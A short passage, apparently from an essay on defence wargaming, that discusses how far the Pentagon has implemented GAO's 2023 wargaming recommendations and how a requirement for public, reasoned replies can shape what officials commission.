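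GAO's review of wargaming gives some evidence of what a public demand for answers achieves. In 2023 the Pentagon agreed with all ten of its recommendations. By GAO's latest published count, mostly from December 2025, the Pentagon had carried out three, each of which was for one armed service to sort out training for its own wargamers. All five recommendations addressed to the secretary of defense for the whole department were still open, and several of them depended on one another. Addressing a recommendation to a named official seems to help when that official can act alone. However, the services also had the easier tasks, and the Army and Marine Corps had not finished theirs.

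An official who must reply in public has a reason to commission fewer games or ask safer questions. Organisers can reduce that incentive by agreeing in advance that the official may reject any finding if the reply explains why. In 1964, George Ball asked for little more than this kind of reasoned reply to the SIGMA results.
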